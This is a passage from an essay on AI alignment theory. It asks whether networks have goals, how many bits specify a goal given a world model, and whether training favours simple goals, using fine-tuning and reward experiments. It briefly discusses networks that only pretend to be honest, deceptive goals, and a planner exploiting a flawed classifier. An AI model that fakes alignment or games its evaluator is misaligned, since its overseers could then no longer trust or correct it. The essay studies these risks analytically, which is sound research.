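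Shah objected that a policy can have a short description without having a goal. A policy that always takes action A has about the shortest description possible, but it has no goal in the ordinary sense. An agent that aimed to keep taking action A would protect its ability to do so, which this policy doesn't do.

The post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system has a goal if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour works by treating it as maximizing something. If a robot only twitches, a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts its behaviour. Another program could make the same predictions by modelling the whole world and choosing the movements whose consequences match those of the robot's actual twitches, but it would be much longer. By this test, the robot has no goal.

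In the post's looser version, a system seems to have a goal if treating it as having one is the most practical way to predict it. Shah replied that many people can best predict their laptops this way, but that this is no reason to think laptops are dangerous. The version based on program length is less vulnerable to this objection because it doesn't depend on what the observer knows. In practice, though, that test can only compare programs someone has thought of.

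### A tendency and nothing more

On the least demanding definition, a network has a goal if it tends to bring about certain outcomes in certain situations. It doesn't need to store an objective, and its behaviour doesn't have to fit a single reward function. The table applies all three definitions to some hard cases.

| Policy | Objective represented inside | Most compact explanation | Tendency |
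|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one action | None | Repetition, with no goal | Takes that action everywhere |
| Lookup table of perfect moves | None | Playing to win, in the listed positions | Plays well in the listed positions |
| Minimax search | Winning | Playing to win | Plays well, on new boards too |
| Search combined with a habit of keeping the queen | Winning | Winning without giving up the queen | Usually wins and keeps its queen |

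Shah compares two agents that play tic-tac-toe perfectly, one by applying minimax search to the rules and the other by looking up each position in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax agent still plays perfectly, while the lookup-table agent loses to any competent opponent. Shah therefore treats attributing a goal to an agent as a way of predicting what it will do in new situations.

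This case is awkward for Campolo's proposal. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares with three possible states each, so the table needs at most 19,683 entries, or about 62,000 bits. Most tables of that size have no short description, but a table of perfect moves does, because a short minimax program can print it. The two agents have the same policy in the original game, so no measure of the policy's length can distinguish them. The new rules distinguish them only because Shah's minimax agent reads the rules. If its code contained the old rules, it would keep trying to get three in a row and could make the same losing moves as the table. Distinguishing that agent from the table would require a larger board, for which the table has no entries.

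In the last row, a habit from early training removes every queen sacrifice before the search begins, so even the shortest explanation of the behaviour is longer than the represented objective.

The gap is wider in a hospital planning system that Belrose and Pope (2024) describe in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its represented objective is to avoid lawsuits, but its behaviour depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to propose. With 1,024 proposals per operation, a plan to which the language model gives a probability of one in a billion is proposed in about one in a million operations. Belrose and Pope expect that even with an enormous number of proposals, the system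 would exploit the classifier's errors, for example by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than find ingenious schemes for avoiding lawsuits.

This result depends on a classifier that learned from past plans and has errors that a search can exploit. A chess program's check for checkmate has no such errors, so a program that searches with it behaves much as its objective suggests. How well a represented objective predicts behaviour therefore depends on how accurate it is and what the rest of the network does with it.

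### Why simplicity can't recover a goal from behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour does not determine its goal, and that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem. They write about inferring what people want, but the main steps of their argument apply to any policy, including a trained network's.

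An agent can be modeled as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner p takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, errors and biases. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. An observer who knows π completely, including what the agent would do in situations that haven't come up, still has to find the right pair.

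Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits an agent's behavior, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces that behavior anyway. The watering habits of Anna, the gardener who cares about healthy plants, are therefore compatible with any goal. Whatever an assistant does to serve her, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret (the value it loses compared with the best possible policy) at least half of the largest possible regret.

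Mindermann and Armstrong construct three degenerate planner-reward pairs that fit the policy perfectly and have very short descriptions. A simplicity prior would normally narrow the options, but it does not rule these pairs out.

| Pair | Reward function | Planner | What it implies about Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | 0 for everything | Returns π whatever the reward | She cares about nothing and gardens by rote |
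| (p_g, R_π) | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She values doing exactly what she does |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She hates what she does and always picks what she hates most |

Anyone who has a pair that fits can run p on R to get π, so π is at most slightly more complex than the pair. And anyone who has π can build a degenerate pair from it with a few lines of code. Together, these facts give

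K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair that fits, including the correct one. The constant c is small in any language that can express these operations briefly. If the correct pair takes 100,000 bits and c is 500, none of the three degenerate pairs takes more than 100,500.

The opposite of the correct goal also fits the behavior. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Anna might love healthy plants and garden well, or she might hate them and be so bad at getting what she wants that they always thrive. The two descriptions differ in length by at most two negations.

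The final premise is Mindermann and Armstrong's conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is much longer than the shortest pair that fits. They argue that a reasonable pair would have to specify every human bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and one person's judgement may change from day to day, so even a full record of behaviour leaves many choices open. If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior favours degenerate pairs over the correct one.

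This premise is the weakest part of the argument. A pair can be complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. Perhaps the shortest program for Anna's behaviour runs her planner on her goal. Each degenerate pair would then contain the correct pair and be slightly longer. Mindermann and Armstrong note that a reasonable pair also contains detailed information about how far each action falls short of the ideal, while the degenerate pairs contain only trivial information about this. But if the detailed information follows easily from the shortest program, it adds almost nothing to the length.

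Even if the correct pair is the shortest, the margin may be small and depend on the language. In a language where a double negation takes 20 bits, a simplicity prior makes Anna's love of plants about a million times as probable as her hatred of them. In a language whose built-in search minimizes scores instead of maximizing them, hatred could be the more probable. Mindermann and Armstrong show in an appendix that counting running time doesn't help either, because a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy itself.

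Another objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. A physicist could put the entire history of the universe into the initial conditions and add laws that do nothing, yet Occam's razor works well in physics. But physicists mainly want predictions, and every pair that fits Anna's policy gives the same predictions about her. The choice of pair matters to someone who wants to help her or change her planner. For example, if developers improve a network's planning, a network that was competently pursuing a goal will achieve more of it, but one that was incompetently pursuing the opposite goal could reverse its behaviour.

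If we define a learned goal as the outcome a network steers towards, we exclude all these rivals. Neither a reward of zero nor a reward for taking particular actions specifies an outcome, and Anna steers towards healthy plants whatever she feels about them. But this definition assumes that the agent is roughly competent, and that assumption doesn't come from simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions like this normative assumptions. They conclude that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want.

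Looking inside the agent may also help. In another appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand beats hers, but Bob is betting as if he has it. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants money and, judging by her cards, expects to win. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants him to win and, judging by his confidence, expects that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read her decision procedure could tell them apart by checking whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but only if they knew what each part of the procedure represented. Developers have all of a network's weights, but the weights aren't labelled with what they represent.

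### Whether networks have a separable goal

How much developers could learn from the weights depends partly on whether a network has a distinct part that contains its goal. Carlsmith describes a view in which a network has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine", so changing what is in the slot redirects the whole network. Belrose and Pope reject this picture. They contrast goal realism, the view that goals are more fundamental than behaviour and explain it, with goal reductionism, which they defend. According to goal reductionism, a network learns many habits that different situations activate, and "goal" is a name people give to some of the resulting patterns.

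Belrose and Pope conclude that training is unlikely to produce a network with a slot for a goal and a separate engine that can pursue any goal placed there. Their main argument is that such a network would have to learn and store information irrelevant to its current goal. Training a whole network for one task also usually works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts.

Hubinger and colleagues have a simple model in which cost can instead favour search. Training has a budget of P bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits whenever the network acts. It spreads the rest over N situations, each of which needs a different response. The total for each situation is

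(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 bits, and building a search that contributes 20 bits in each situation uses 4,000 of them. With 10 situations, habits alone provide 1,000 bits per situation, compared with 620 if the network also searches. With 1,000 situations, habits alone provide only 10 bits per situation, compared with 26 with search. Adding search provides more bits per situation when there are more than 200 situations.

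Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on strong simplifying assumptions. They also note that a penalty on running time would discourage search, and that gradient descent may never find a search algorithm if the algorithm improves performance only once most of it is in place. Even a network that searches might be able to pursue only one built-in objective. So even if networks trained on varied tasks often learn to search, Belrose and Pope could be right that goal slots are unlikely.

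Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals have exact contents. A frog snaps at flies, but where nearly all small black dots are flies, snapping at black dots works just as well. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection, because the theory couldn't determine whether the frog aims at flies or at black dots. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, reply that the frog has no such precise inner goal. Evolution and training only have to produce the right behaviour in situations that are likely to arise.

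But the difference between the two goals matters in practice when the situation changes. If someone releases white flies and black pellets, the frog will snap at one, both or neither. Ben, who aims for wet soil, likewise behaves differently from Anna as soon as it rains, whether or not either of them has a precise inner goal. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Reductionism therefore doesn't rule out misaligned generalization.

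It can also miss cases in which a goal does explain behaviour. A woman who wants to be in Edinburgh on Friday books a train, and if the trains stop running she finds a bus, even if she has never taken one. We could predict the bus from her goal but not from a list of her travel habits. If a network plans this way, its goal is more than a label for its past behaviour.

The post *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) compares describing a mind by its goals to drawing a flat map. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and descriptions in terms of goals may similarly distort how common different kinds of mind are. This is a problem for applying a simplicity prior directly to goals, because training adjusts weights. The goal with the shortest description is the most likely result only if training can also produce it with comparatively simple changes to the weights.

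The dispute also matters for measuring how long a goal is. If a network has a goal slot, the goal is only as long as the slot's contents, and Carlsmith's estimate that it takes 50 bits to aim at one concept instead of another is plausible. If the network's behaviour comes from thousands of habits, a goal of that length could at best summarize the behaviour approximately.

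## How long a goal is once the network knows the world

Carlsmith's figure of 50 bits is a conditional complexity, because it takes the network's concepts as given. The absolute complexity of the same goal includes the concepts too, and it can be far greater. The following inequality connects the two:

K(goal) ≤ K(world model) + K(goal given world model) + c

It holds because a program can first write out the world model and then use it to specify the goal. For Anna, the gardener who cares about healthy plants, K(world model) is the length needed to describe everything she knows about plants, soil and weather. K(goal given world model) is only the length needed to single out plant health from the things she knows about. Carl, who wants the household's orchids, needs much the same botany, so the two goals share most of their absolute complexity.

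### Why human values may need a long description

The thesis that human values are complex is about descriptions written from scratch. In *Complexity of value* (2016), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines programmers who must write an AI's preferences in full, without the AI learning more from people afterwards. According to the thesis, these preferences would have to contain a large amount of data, and an AI with any simple goal would act badly.

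Yudkowsky's main evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These values don't seem to reduce to one another. A little more freedom often makes people a little happier, so a weak agent that cared only about happiness might promote freedom. A powerful agent with the same goal would instead produce a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness.

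The thesis holds that human values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates, and that attempts to compress them into one principle fail. It also holds that these values are fragile, so a description with a small part missing can lose most of what matters. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description might achieve none of the value instead of 95 percent, perhaps because the missing bytes contained the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy a good life.

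Yudkowsky also supports the claim about compression by noting that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. The true share is below one in 10^23. But this argument is about all possible strings, and evolution and culture didn't produce human values at random. Most strings as long as a novel have no short description either, yet ordinary software compresses novels well. Frankena's list and the record of failed reductions are better evidence for the claim than this argument.

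The thesis concerns descriptions that developers could actually use, which makes it closer in spirit to epiplexity than to strict Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky sets aside short programs that would find values like ours by simulating whole evolutionary histories, because they would need unrealistic amounts of computation and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species on the way.

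### A pointer instead of a definition

The thesis allows for an AI that learns what people value, and a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about it. If the network's world model already contains a good concept of human values, a short specification can make that concept the goal without defining the values again. This specification is called a pointer. Carlsmith credits the idea to Evan Hubinger, the lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", and describes a pointer as an instruction like "go for that", where "that" refers to something in the world model.

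A network that has learned the details of human customs from text stores them in its world model whatever its goal is, so its goal can refer to them without repeating them. This is an answer to the objection that the intended goal is too long for training to produce. The answer doesn't apply to a network trained in a closed simulator, which hasn't learned those details.

The reply doesn't show that training will produce the right pointer, since Carl too knows what the household wants. A network trained on text also learns many concepts close to the intended one, such as what people say they value, what they approve of while watching, and what earns a high rating. Each may have a short pointer, and in training, pursuing any of them may nearly always lead to the same behaviour.

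Fragility therefore remains a problem, even though there are fewer possible goals to choose among. Yudkowsky worries that examples might leave 50 of the 1,000 bytes, or 400 bits, undetermined. If a network already has four candidate concepts, the examples may leave only two bits undetermined, but getting those two wrong could be just as bad as getting the 400 wrong.

### Two estimates of a goal's length

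Carlsmith estimates both the absolute and the conditional cost of a goal such as honesty. For the absolute cost, he starts from a language model with a trillion weights. He assumes that it spends at most 1 percent of its capacity on concepts as complex as honesty and that it knows at least 10,000 of them. Then

(1,000,000,000,000 × 0.01) / 10,000 = 1,000,000

so honesty takes at most about a million weights, which he considers a conservative figure. At the rate of about 1 bit per weight from *Requential Coding*, that is a million bits, the size of two compressed novels.

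This estimate is useful as an order of magnitude, not as a strict limit, because it changes in proportion to its assumptions. If such concepts take up 10 percent of the capacity, it rises to 10 million weights. If the network has learned 500,000 of them, roughly the number of words in a large dictionary, it falls to 20,000. The estimate is also an average, and honesty could be well above it. Honesty presumably shares weights with belief, speech and deceit too, so it has no definite number of weights of its own.

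As Carlsmith points out, a network that only pretends to be honest also has to understand honesty. Both networks therefore need the million bits that describe the concept, and the only difference in length is the bits needed to point to it. The million bits would be a huge disadvantage for an honest goal if a network with some other goal could do without the concept.

To estimate how many extra weights the intended goal needs, Carlsmith supposes that the world model contains 2^50 concepts that could become goals, or about a million billion. Each concept could have its own string of 50 bits, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one weight, pointing to the intended goal takes at most about 50 more weights than pointing to the simplest alternative, which is one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion weights.

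This estimate has four assumptions that could fail:

- **The network uses an efficient code.** Nobody designed the code, and a network might spend thousands of weights where 50 would do.
- **The intended goal has a pointer of roughly average length.** If some concepts have pointers shorter than 50 bits, others need longer ones, because 2^50 codes of 50 bits each already have the maximum total weight of 1.
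- **The intended goal is a single item on the list.** A network with a trillion weights can't store a million billion concepts separately, so most of them must be combinations. If it has 65,536 basic concepts, each takes 16 bits to name, and 50 bits are enough for about three. A goal that combines ten takes 160.
- **The network has somewhere to put a pointer.** Belrose and Pope, who doubt that networks have goal slots, would reject this.

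Carlsmith doesn't rely heavily on the estimate either, and expects the details to be tricky. His comparison with the network's total capacity may also understate the importance of 50 bits. Under a standard simplicity prior, a 50-bit difference favours the shorter goal by a million billion to one, however many weights the network has. The difference is negligible only if training penalises extra length much more weakly than that prior does. This matters most in the dispute over deceptive goals.

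### Whether complex concepts are harder to point to

A concept that takes many bits to define may still take few to point to. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect, impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi probably takes more weights to represent. But once a network has both concepts, "go for that" is the same instruction for either, and it isn't obvious why aiming at wabi-sabi should take more weights than aiming at pleasure.

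Pointing to a complex concept would take more bits than pointing to a simple one if the network kept its concepts in something like a numbered database, with the simplest first. In Carlsmith's illustration, pleasure takes 23 weights to represent and is stored at number 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 weights and is stored at number 125,355. In binary, 15 takes 4 digits and 125,355 takes 17, so wabi-sabi needs 9,977 more weights to represent but only 13 more bits to point to. Under a standard simplicity prior, those 13 bits still favor pleasure as the goal by about 8,000 to one.

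Carlsmith notes that the illustration assumes this order, and that someone would need to explain why a network should store its simplest concepts where they are easiest to find. A more natural order would put the most useful concepts first. He remarks that although hydrogen is much easier to define in terms of physics, people find "threat" a simpler concept than "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered more to our ancestors. If usefulness determines the order, human values could have a short pointer despite their long definition, because a network that predicts human text has to use them constantly.

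### Names that get shorter with use

Alignment researchers have made this idea precise for an idealised network. Suppose that training produces something close to the shortest program that fits the data. The program contains a world model built from reusable parts, and fine-tuning adds a short algorithm that refers to those parts by name. To keep the whole program short, the parts it refers to most often should have the shortest names, just as Morse code uses a single dot for E. The best length for the name of a concept x is about

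−log₂(references to x / references to all concepts)

A concept that the program refers to half as often as another therefore has a name one bit longer. The name's length depends on how often the program's text refers to the concept, not on how often the word appears in the training text or how often the program runs the part that refers to it.

Suppose a gardening network's program contains about a billion (2^30) references. The network's training covered watering in great detail, so the program refers to wet soil 16 times as often as to plant health.

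| | Wet soil | Plant health |
|---|---|---|
| References in the program | 16,384 | 1,024 |
| Share of all references | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Length of name | 16 bits | 20 bits |
| Share of references that follow "care about" | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 8 |
| Length of name after "care about" | 10 bits | 3 bits |

Ben's goal of wet soil has a 16-bit name and Anna's goal of plant health has a 20-bit name, so a standard simplicity prior favours Ben's goal by 16 to 1, provided both fit the training data. The definitions of the two goals don't affect this ratio.

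The last two rows show the effect of context. A truly minimal program would also use the fact that some names tend to follow others, so the length of a name depends on its probability given what comes before it. If the program often represents people who care about plant health and seldom people who care about wet soil, plant health has the shorter name in that position. The odds are then 128 to 1 in favour of Anna's goal. So even within this model, we can't tell which goal is simpler by counting how often each concept occurs.

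If the model is right, developers could influence a goal's length by choosing the training data. In the strongest version of this claim, doubling the number of examples that require a concept shortens its name by one bit, so developers could remove plant health's four-bit disadvantage by providing 16 times as many examples that require it. The proposed mechanism is that more examples lead the network to model the concept in more detail, and a more detailed model contains more references to it.

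This strong version is doubtful because it requires each doubling of the examples to double the network's references to the concept. A million copies of the same sentence would not make the network refer to plant health in new places. A weaker version is more plausible, in which doubling the examples saves one bit only if the new ones use the concept in new ways.

Text can also give a name to something that previously needed a phrase. A goal that combines four concepts with names of 15 bits each takes 60 bits to specify. But if people write about the combination until it becomes one of the trillion most notable things in the world model, a single name of about 40 bits is enough. Saving 20 bits makes the goal about a million times as likely under a standard simplicity prior. Discussing a harmful goal at length would have the same effect as discussing the intended one.

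This argument assumes that networks resemble very short programs that call their parts by name, and there is little evidence that current networks do. The conclusion that a goal's length depends on the data may hold without that assumption, but the figure of one bit per doubling probably doesn't.

### How small a change redirects a trained network

Fine-tuning experiments measure this more directly. If a small change to the weights alters a network's behaviour, the new behaviour has a short description given the original network.

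The older experiments measured intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable values that fine-tuning needs to work. As with the restricted digit network, training could move the weights only along a few random directions. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) applied this to two networks from RoBERTa, an early family of language models. The larger network had 335 million weights, and it needed 207 adjustable values to reach 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller network needed 896.

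These numbers are also evidence of how common good solutions are. A random line through a room will almost certainly miss a thread hanging in it, but it will hit a wall. Similarly, a few random directions are likely to lead to a good network only if a very large set of nearby networks would work. Urdshals and colleagues caution that it is unclear how this dimension relates to the complexity of the whole pretrained network. The dimension measures how much the network still has to change and doesn't include what it already knew.

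A common current method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

At rank one, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A a single row. The adapter detects one pattern in the input and pushes the output in one direction, in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that such an adapter gave a 32-billion-weight model 73 to 90 percent of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning. The adapter still had roughly 10 million adjustable weights, about 0.03 percent as many as full fine-tuning.

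In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the update far smaller. Their method uses a seed to generate fixed random changes that recombine the strongest directions in each table of weights. Training adjusts only how much of each change to add, and many tables share these numbers. With 13 numbers of 16 bits each, reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76 to 91 percent. The new network therefore takes only 208 bits to describe, given the original network, the seed and the code that applies the update. Zhu and colleagues used the same method to get the short descriptions in their generalization bounds.

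The size of the improvement depends on the test. In a second set of experiments with a different baseline, the same model started at 88.2 percent on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers (208 bits) raised its score only to 91.8 percent. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, which is about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights, which raised the average to 55.2 percent.

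How many numbers an update needs also depends on the model. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested updates of one to four numbers on several model families. On a harder mathematics test, a four-number update improved the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 points with reinforcement learning and by 10.3 with a search method that doesn't use gradients. Base models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families improved by at most 1.9 points. Morris and colleagues had found that Llama models need about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models, and they mention evidence that Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining. These results fit the idea that a pointer is short only when the world model already contains what it points to.

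A prompt can be a short description too. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's complexity given a network as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the network's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter, and the network helps to compress the text. A 4,358-bit program raised a pretrained model with 32 billion weights to 72.2 percent on GSM8K, while no pretrained model in the study scored above 29.6 percent without help.

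They also measured how training changes this length. With a randomly initialised network, no program they tried scored above 1.1 percent on GSM8K. With the pretrained version of the same 7-billion-weight model, the best score was 67.6 percent, but reaching it took a program of about 5 million bits. After the developers trained the model further, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. Pretraining gave the model the skill, and the later training shortened the program needed to use it, perhaps partly because that training included GSM8K problems. All the lengths are upper bounds and exclude the standard software libraries.

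### How many bits a reward supplies

Small updates can work in reinforcement learning partly because rewards contain so little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from an AI company that sells fine-tuning, estimates that the usual method learns about one bit from each episode, meaning one attempt at a problem. The update after an episode has the form

G = S × A

where S is the direction in weight space that would make the network's answer more likely, and A is a score for how good the answer was. The network's own output determines S, so S says nothing new about what the developers reward. Only A does. If A can take B different values, the episode supplies at most log₂ B bits about the reward function, which is one bit when an answer is simply right or wrong. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the network learns nothing.

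In one of the company's experiments, a network attempted about 10,000 problems 32 times each, so it received at most about 320,000 bits, one per attempt. A rank-one adapter for that network has 3 million weights, more than enough to store that information, and training only the adapter worked as well as full fine-tuning. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, so it received at most about 5.3 million bits.

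These figures agree with the limit set by the training program. Anyone with the original network, the code, the problems and the seed can regenerate every answer the network gave, and needs only the list of rewards to repeat the training. If a program awards the rewards by checking an answer key, the key can replace that list. At 10 bits per answer, the key to 10,000 problems takes 100,000 bits.

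Supervised fine-tuning, in which a network imitates example answers, supplies far more information than reinforcement learning, because every token of an example is something to predict. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is why it does badly with tiny updates, since the training doesn't separate the features that matter from incidental ones, and the incidental ones take up the limited room. With an update of 13 numbers, supervised fine-tuning reached only 83 percent on GSM8K, against 91 percent for reinforcement learning.

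Even so, 320,000 bits is much more than it takes to specify a pointer. Fifty well-chosen rewards could in principle pick out one of 2^50 concepts, just as 50 yes-or-no questions could. But rewards can only distinguish between candidate goals if they differ from one goal to another, and in a dry spring they would be the same for Anna's goal and Ben's.

### What small updates show about goals

Nearly all these experiments measured skills. A network that solves more mathematics problems may be steering towards the same outcome as before, just as Anna could learn to prune from a leaflet without caring about anything new. Morris and colleagues suggest that the network already had the knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Kulkarni and colleagues report results consistent with this. When they cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, about a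 third of the length that Morris and colleagues allowed in their harder experiments, even a large adapter improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by only 2.9 points.

Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case. If a few random directions contain a good solution, many different changes to the network must improve its score. There may be many ways to make a network write out more steps, but fewer to make it value honesty even when nobody can check. Yudkowsky also argues that finding the truth has a simple core, roughly to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, and that human values have no such core. Someone who accepts the complexity thesis could therefore expect small updates to work for reasoning but not for values.

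Other experiments come closer to dispositions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied adapters that had taught networks something the training examples never stated. Apart from differences in size and sign, the adapters added almost the same vector to the network's internal activity whatever the text, including a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that fixed vectors could reproduce much of what reinforcement learning did to image generators. Random vectors of the same size made the images worse, so the direction mattered.

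Such a vector contains thousands of numbers, but it can have a very short description. To make a network talk like a pirate, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) added the phrase "respond in pirate speak" to 100 prompts and averaged the resulting change in the network's internal activity. Anyone with the network, the prompts and the averaging code can recompute the vector from that phrase, which is 23 characters, or 184 bits, long. This is about as close as current methods come to a pointer, because a few words pick out a concept the network already has and make it control the network's behaviour. But talking like a pirate is a style of speech rather than an outcome the network steers towards. Better evidence about goals comes from experiments in which narrow fine-tuning changes a network's behaviour much more broadly.

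Given these measurements, developers who have changed a network by only a few hundred bits can't conclude that its goal is the same as before. An update of 208 bits can take 2^208 different values, far more than Carlsmith's 2^50 concepts, though there may be no value that would make a particular concept the network's goal.

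## Which kinds of simplicity training favours

A goal's short description makes it a likely result of training only if training tends to favour short descriptions. Most of the direct evidence concerns functions (which output a network gives for each input) rather than goals. Common networks favour simple functions even before training, and gradient descent largely keeps that preference on tasks that are easy to learn. But researchers measure simplicity in several ways, and a function that is simple by one measure can be complex by another.

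### Five measures of simplicity

A function that takes seven binary digits and returns 0 or 1 has 128 possible inputs, so it can be written as a list of 128 outputs. One such function, parity, returns 1 if an odd number of the digits are 1s.

| Measure | What makes a function simple | Parity of seven digits |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | A short program computes it | Simple: count the 1s and check whether the total is odd |
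| Lempel–Ziv complexity | Its list of outputs mostly repeats earlier stretches of the list | Fairly simple: later blocks repeat earlier ones |
| Smoothness, or low frequency | Small changes to the input rarely change the output | As complex as possible: changing any digit changes the output |
| Volume in parameter space | A large share of weight settings produce it | Depends on the network, and is zero if the network has only one ordinary unit |
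| Number of parameters used | A few adjustable numbers are enough to produce it | Depends on the network, and is one if a unit can compute a cosine |

Lempel–Ziv complexity is based on a compression method that looks for repeated stretches of data. Researchers often use it as a stand-in for program length because it is quick to compute. But the two can differ greatly. A short program can print the digits of pi, for example, even though they contain hardly any repetition that compression can use. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, therefore exclude systems that often produce such outputs from their predictions.

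Counting parameters can also be a misleading way to measure simplicity. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter, α. Any number of points can be positioned so that, however they are then divided into two groups, some value of α reproduces the division.

### Why a function with a large volume has a short description

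A network's weights determine its function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) named this correspondence the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, a single unit with two binary inputs might output 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1.5, it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and doubling all three numbers leaves this function unchanged.

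A function's volume is the probability that a network with random weights computes it, where the weights are usually drawn from the same distribution as the starting weights in training. If training worked by drawing random weights until a network fitted the data, it would most often produce functions with large volumes. The local learning coefficient describes a related volume, around one trained network.

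An upper bound connects volume to description length. Leonid Levin proved the original version in 1974 for random programs on a universal computer, one that can run any program. Dingle and colleagues derive a version for simpler systems. Applied to a network whose weights have limited precision, with every setting equally likely, the proof goes as follows:

1. A program goes through every possible setting of the weights, runs the network on every input and records the resulting function.
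2. It counts how often each function f occurs, which gives the function's volume P(f).
3. It assigns each function a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, using a standard method that gives common functions short codewords.
4. Anyone with this program can recover f from its codeword.

The program itself is short if the network's architecture is short to describe. Therefore

K(f given the map) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c

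or, rearranged,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f given the map) + c)

A function produced by one in 1,024 weight settings has a description of about 10 bits plus the constant. Running the program that decodes this description would take far too long in practice, because it would have to go through the 2^32,000 possible settings of a network with 2,000 weights of 16 bits each, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time.

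The bound shows only that if some functions have much larger volumes than others, those functions must be simple. It doesn't show that networks prefer simple functions, since it would also hold if all 2^128 functions of seven digits had the same volume.

### Why the converse fails

A short description doesn't guarantee a large volume of parameter space. The guarantee would hold for a universal computer, because if an output has a k-bit program, random input bits will produce it with probability at least 2^−k. Ordinary networks can't run arbitrary programs, so this minimum doesn't apply to them.

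The single unit above shows how far a simple function can fall below the bound. To compute the parity of two digits, it must output 1 for the inputs 1,0 and 0,1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. Adding them gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. It must output 0 for 0,0 and 1,1, so b and w₁ + w₂ + b must both be zero or less, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both inequalities, so parity has zero volume in this network even though it takes only a few words to describe.

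Less extreme cases occur in nature. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) compares two shapes that a 15-unit RNA molecule can fold into. The shapes have the same estimated complexity, but random sequences produce one about 560 times as often as the other. The rarer shape needs several isolated bonds, which are difficult to form in RNA.

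Outputs whose probability is at least 11 bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about one in 1,000, up to a constant factor, so a random draw will seldom land on one. But a particular simple function may still be among them.

A goal's short description is not enough to show that training is likely to produce it. A pointer to the intended goal might be only 50 bits long in some language, even if very few settings of the network's weights would make it pursue that goal. Showing that many settings would do so requires evidence about the network itself.

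### Drawing networks at random

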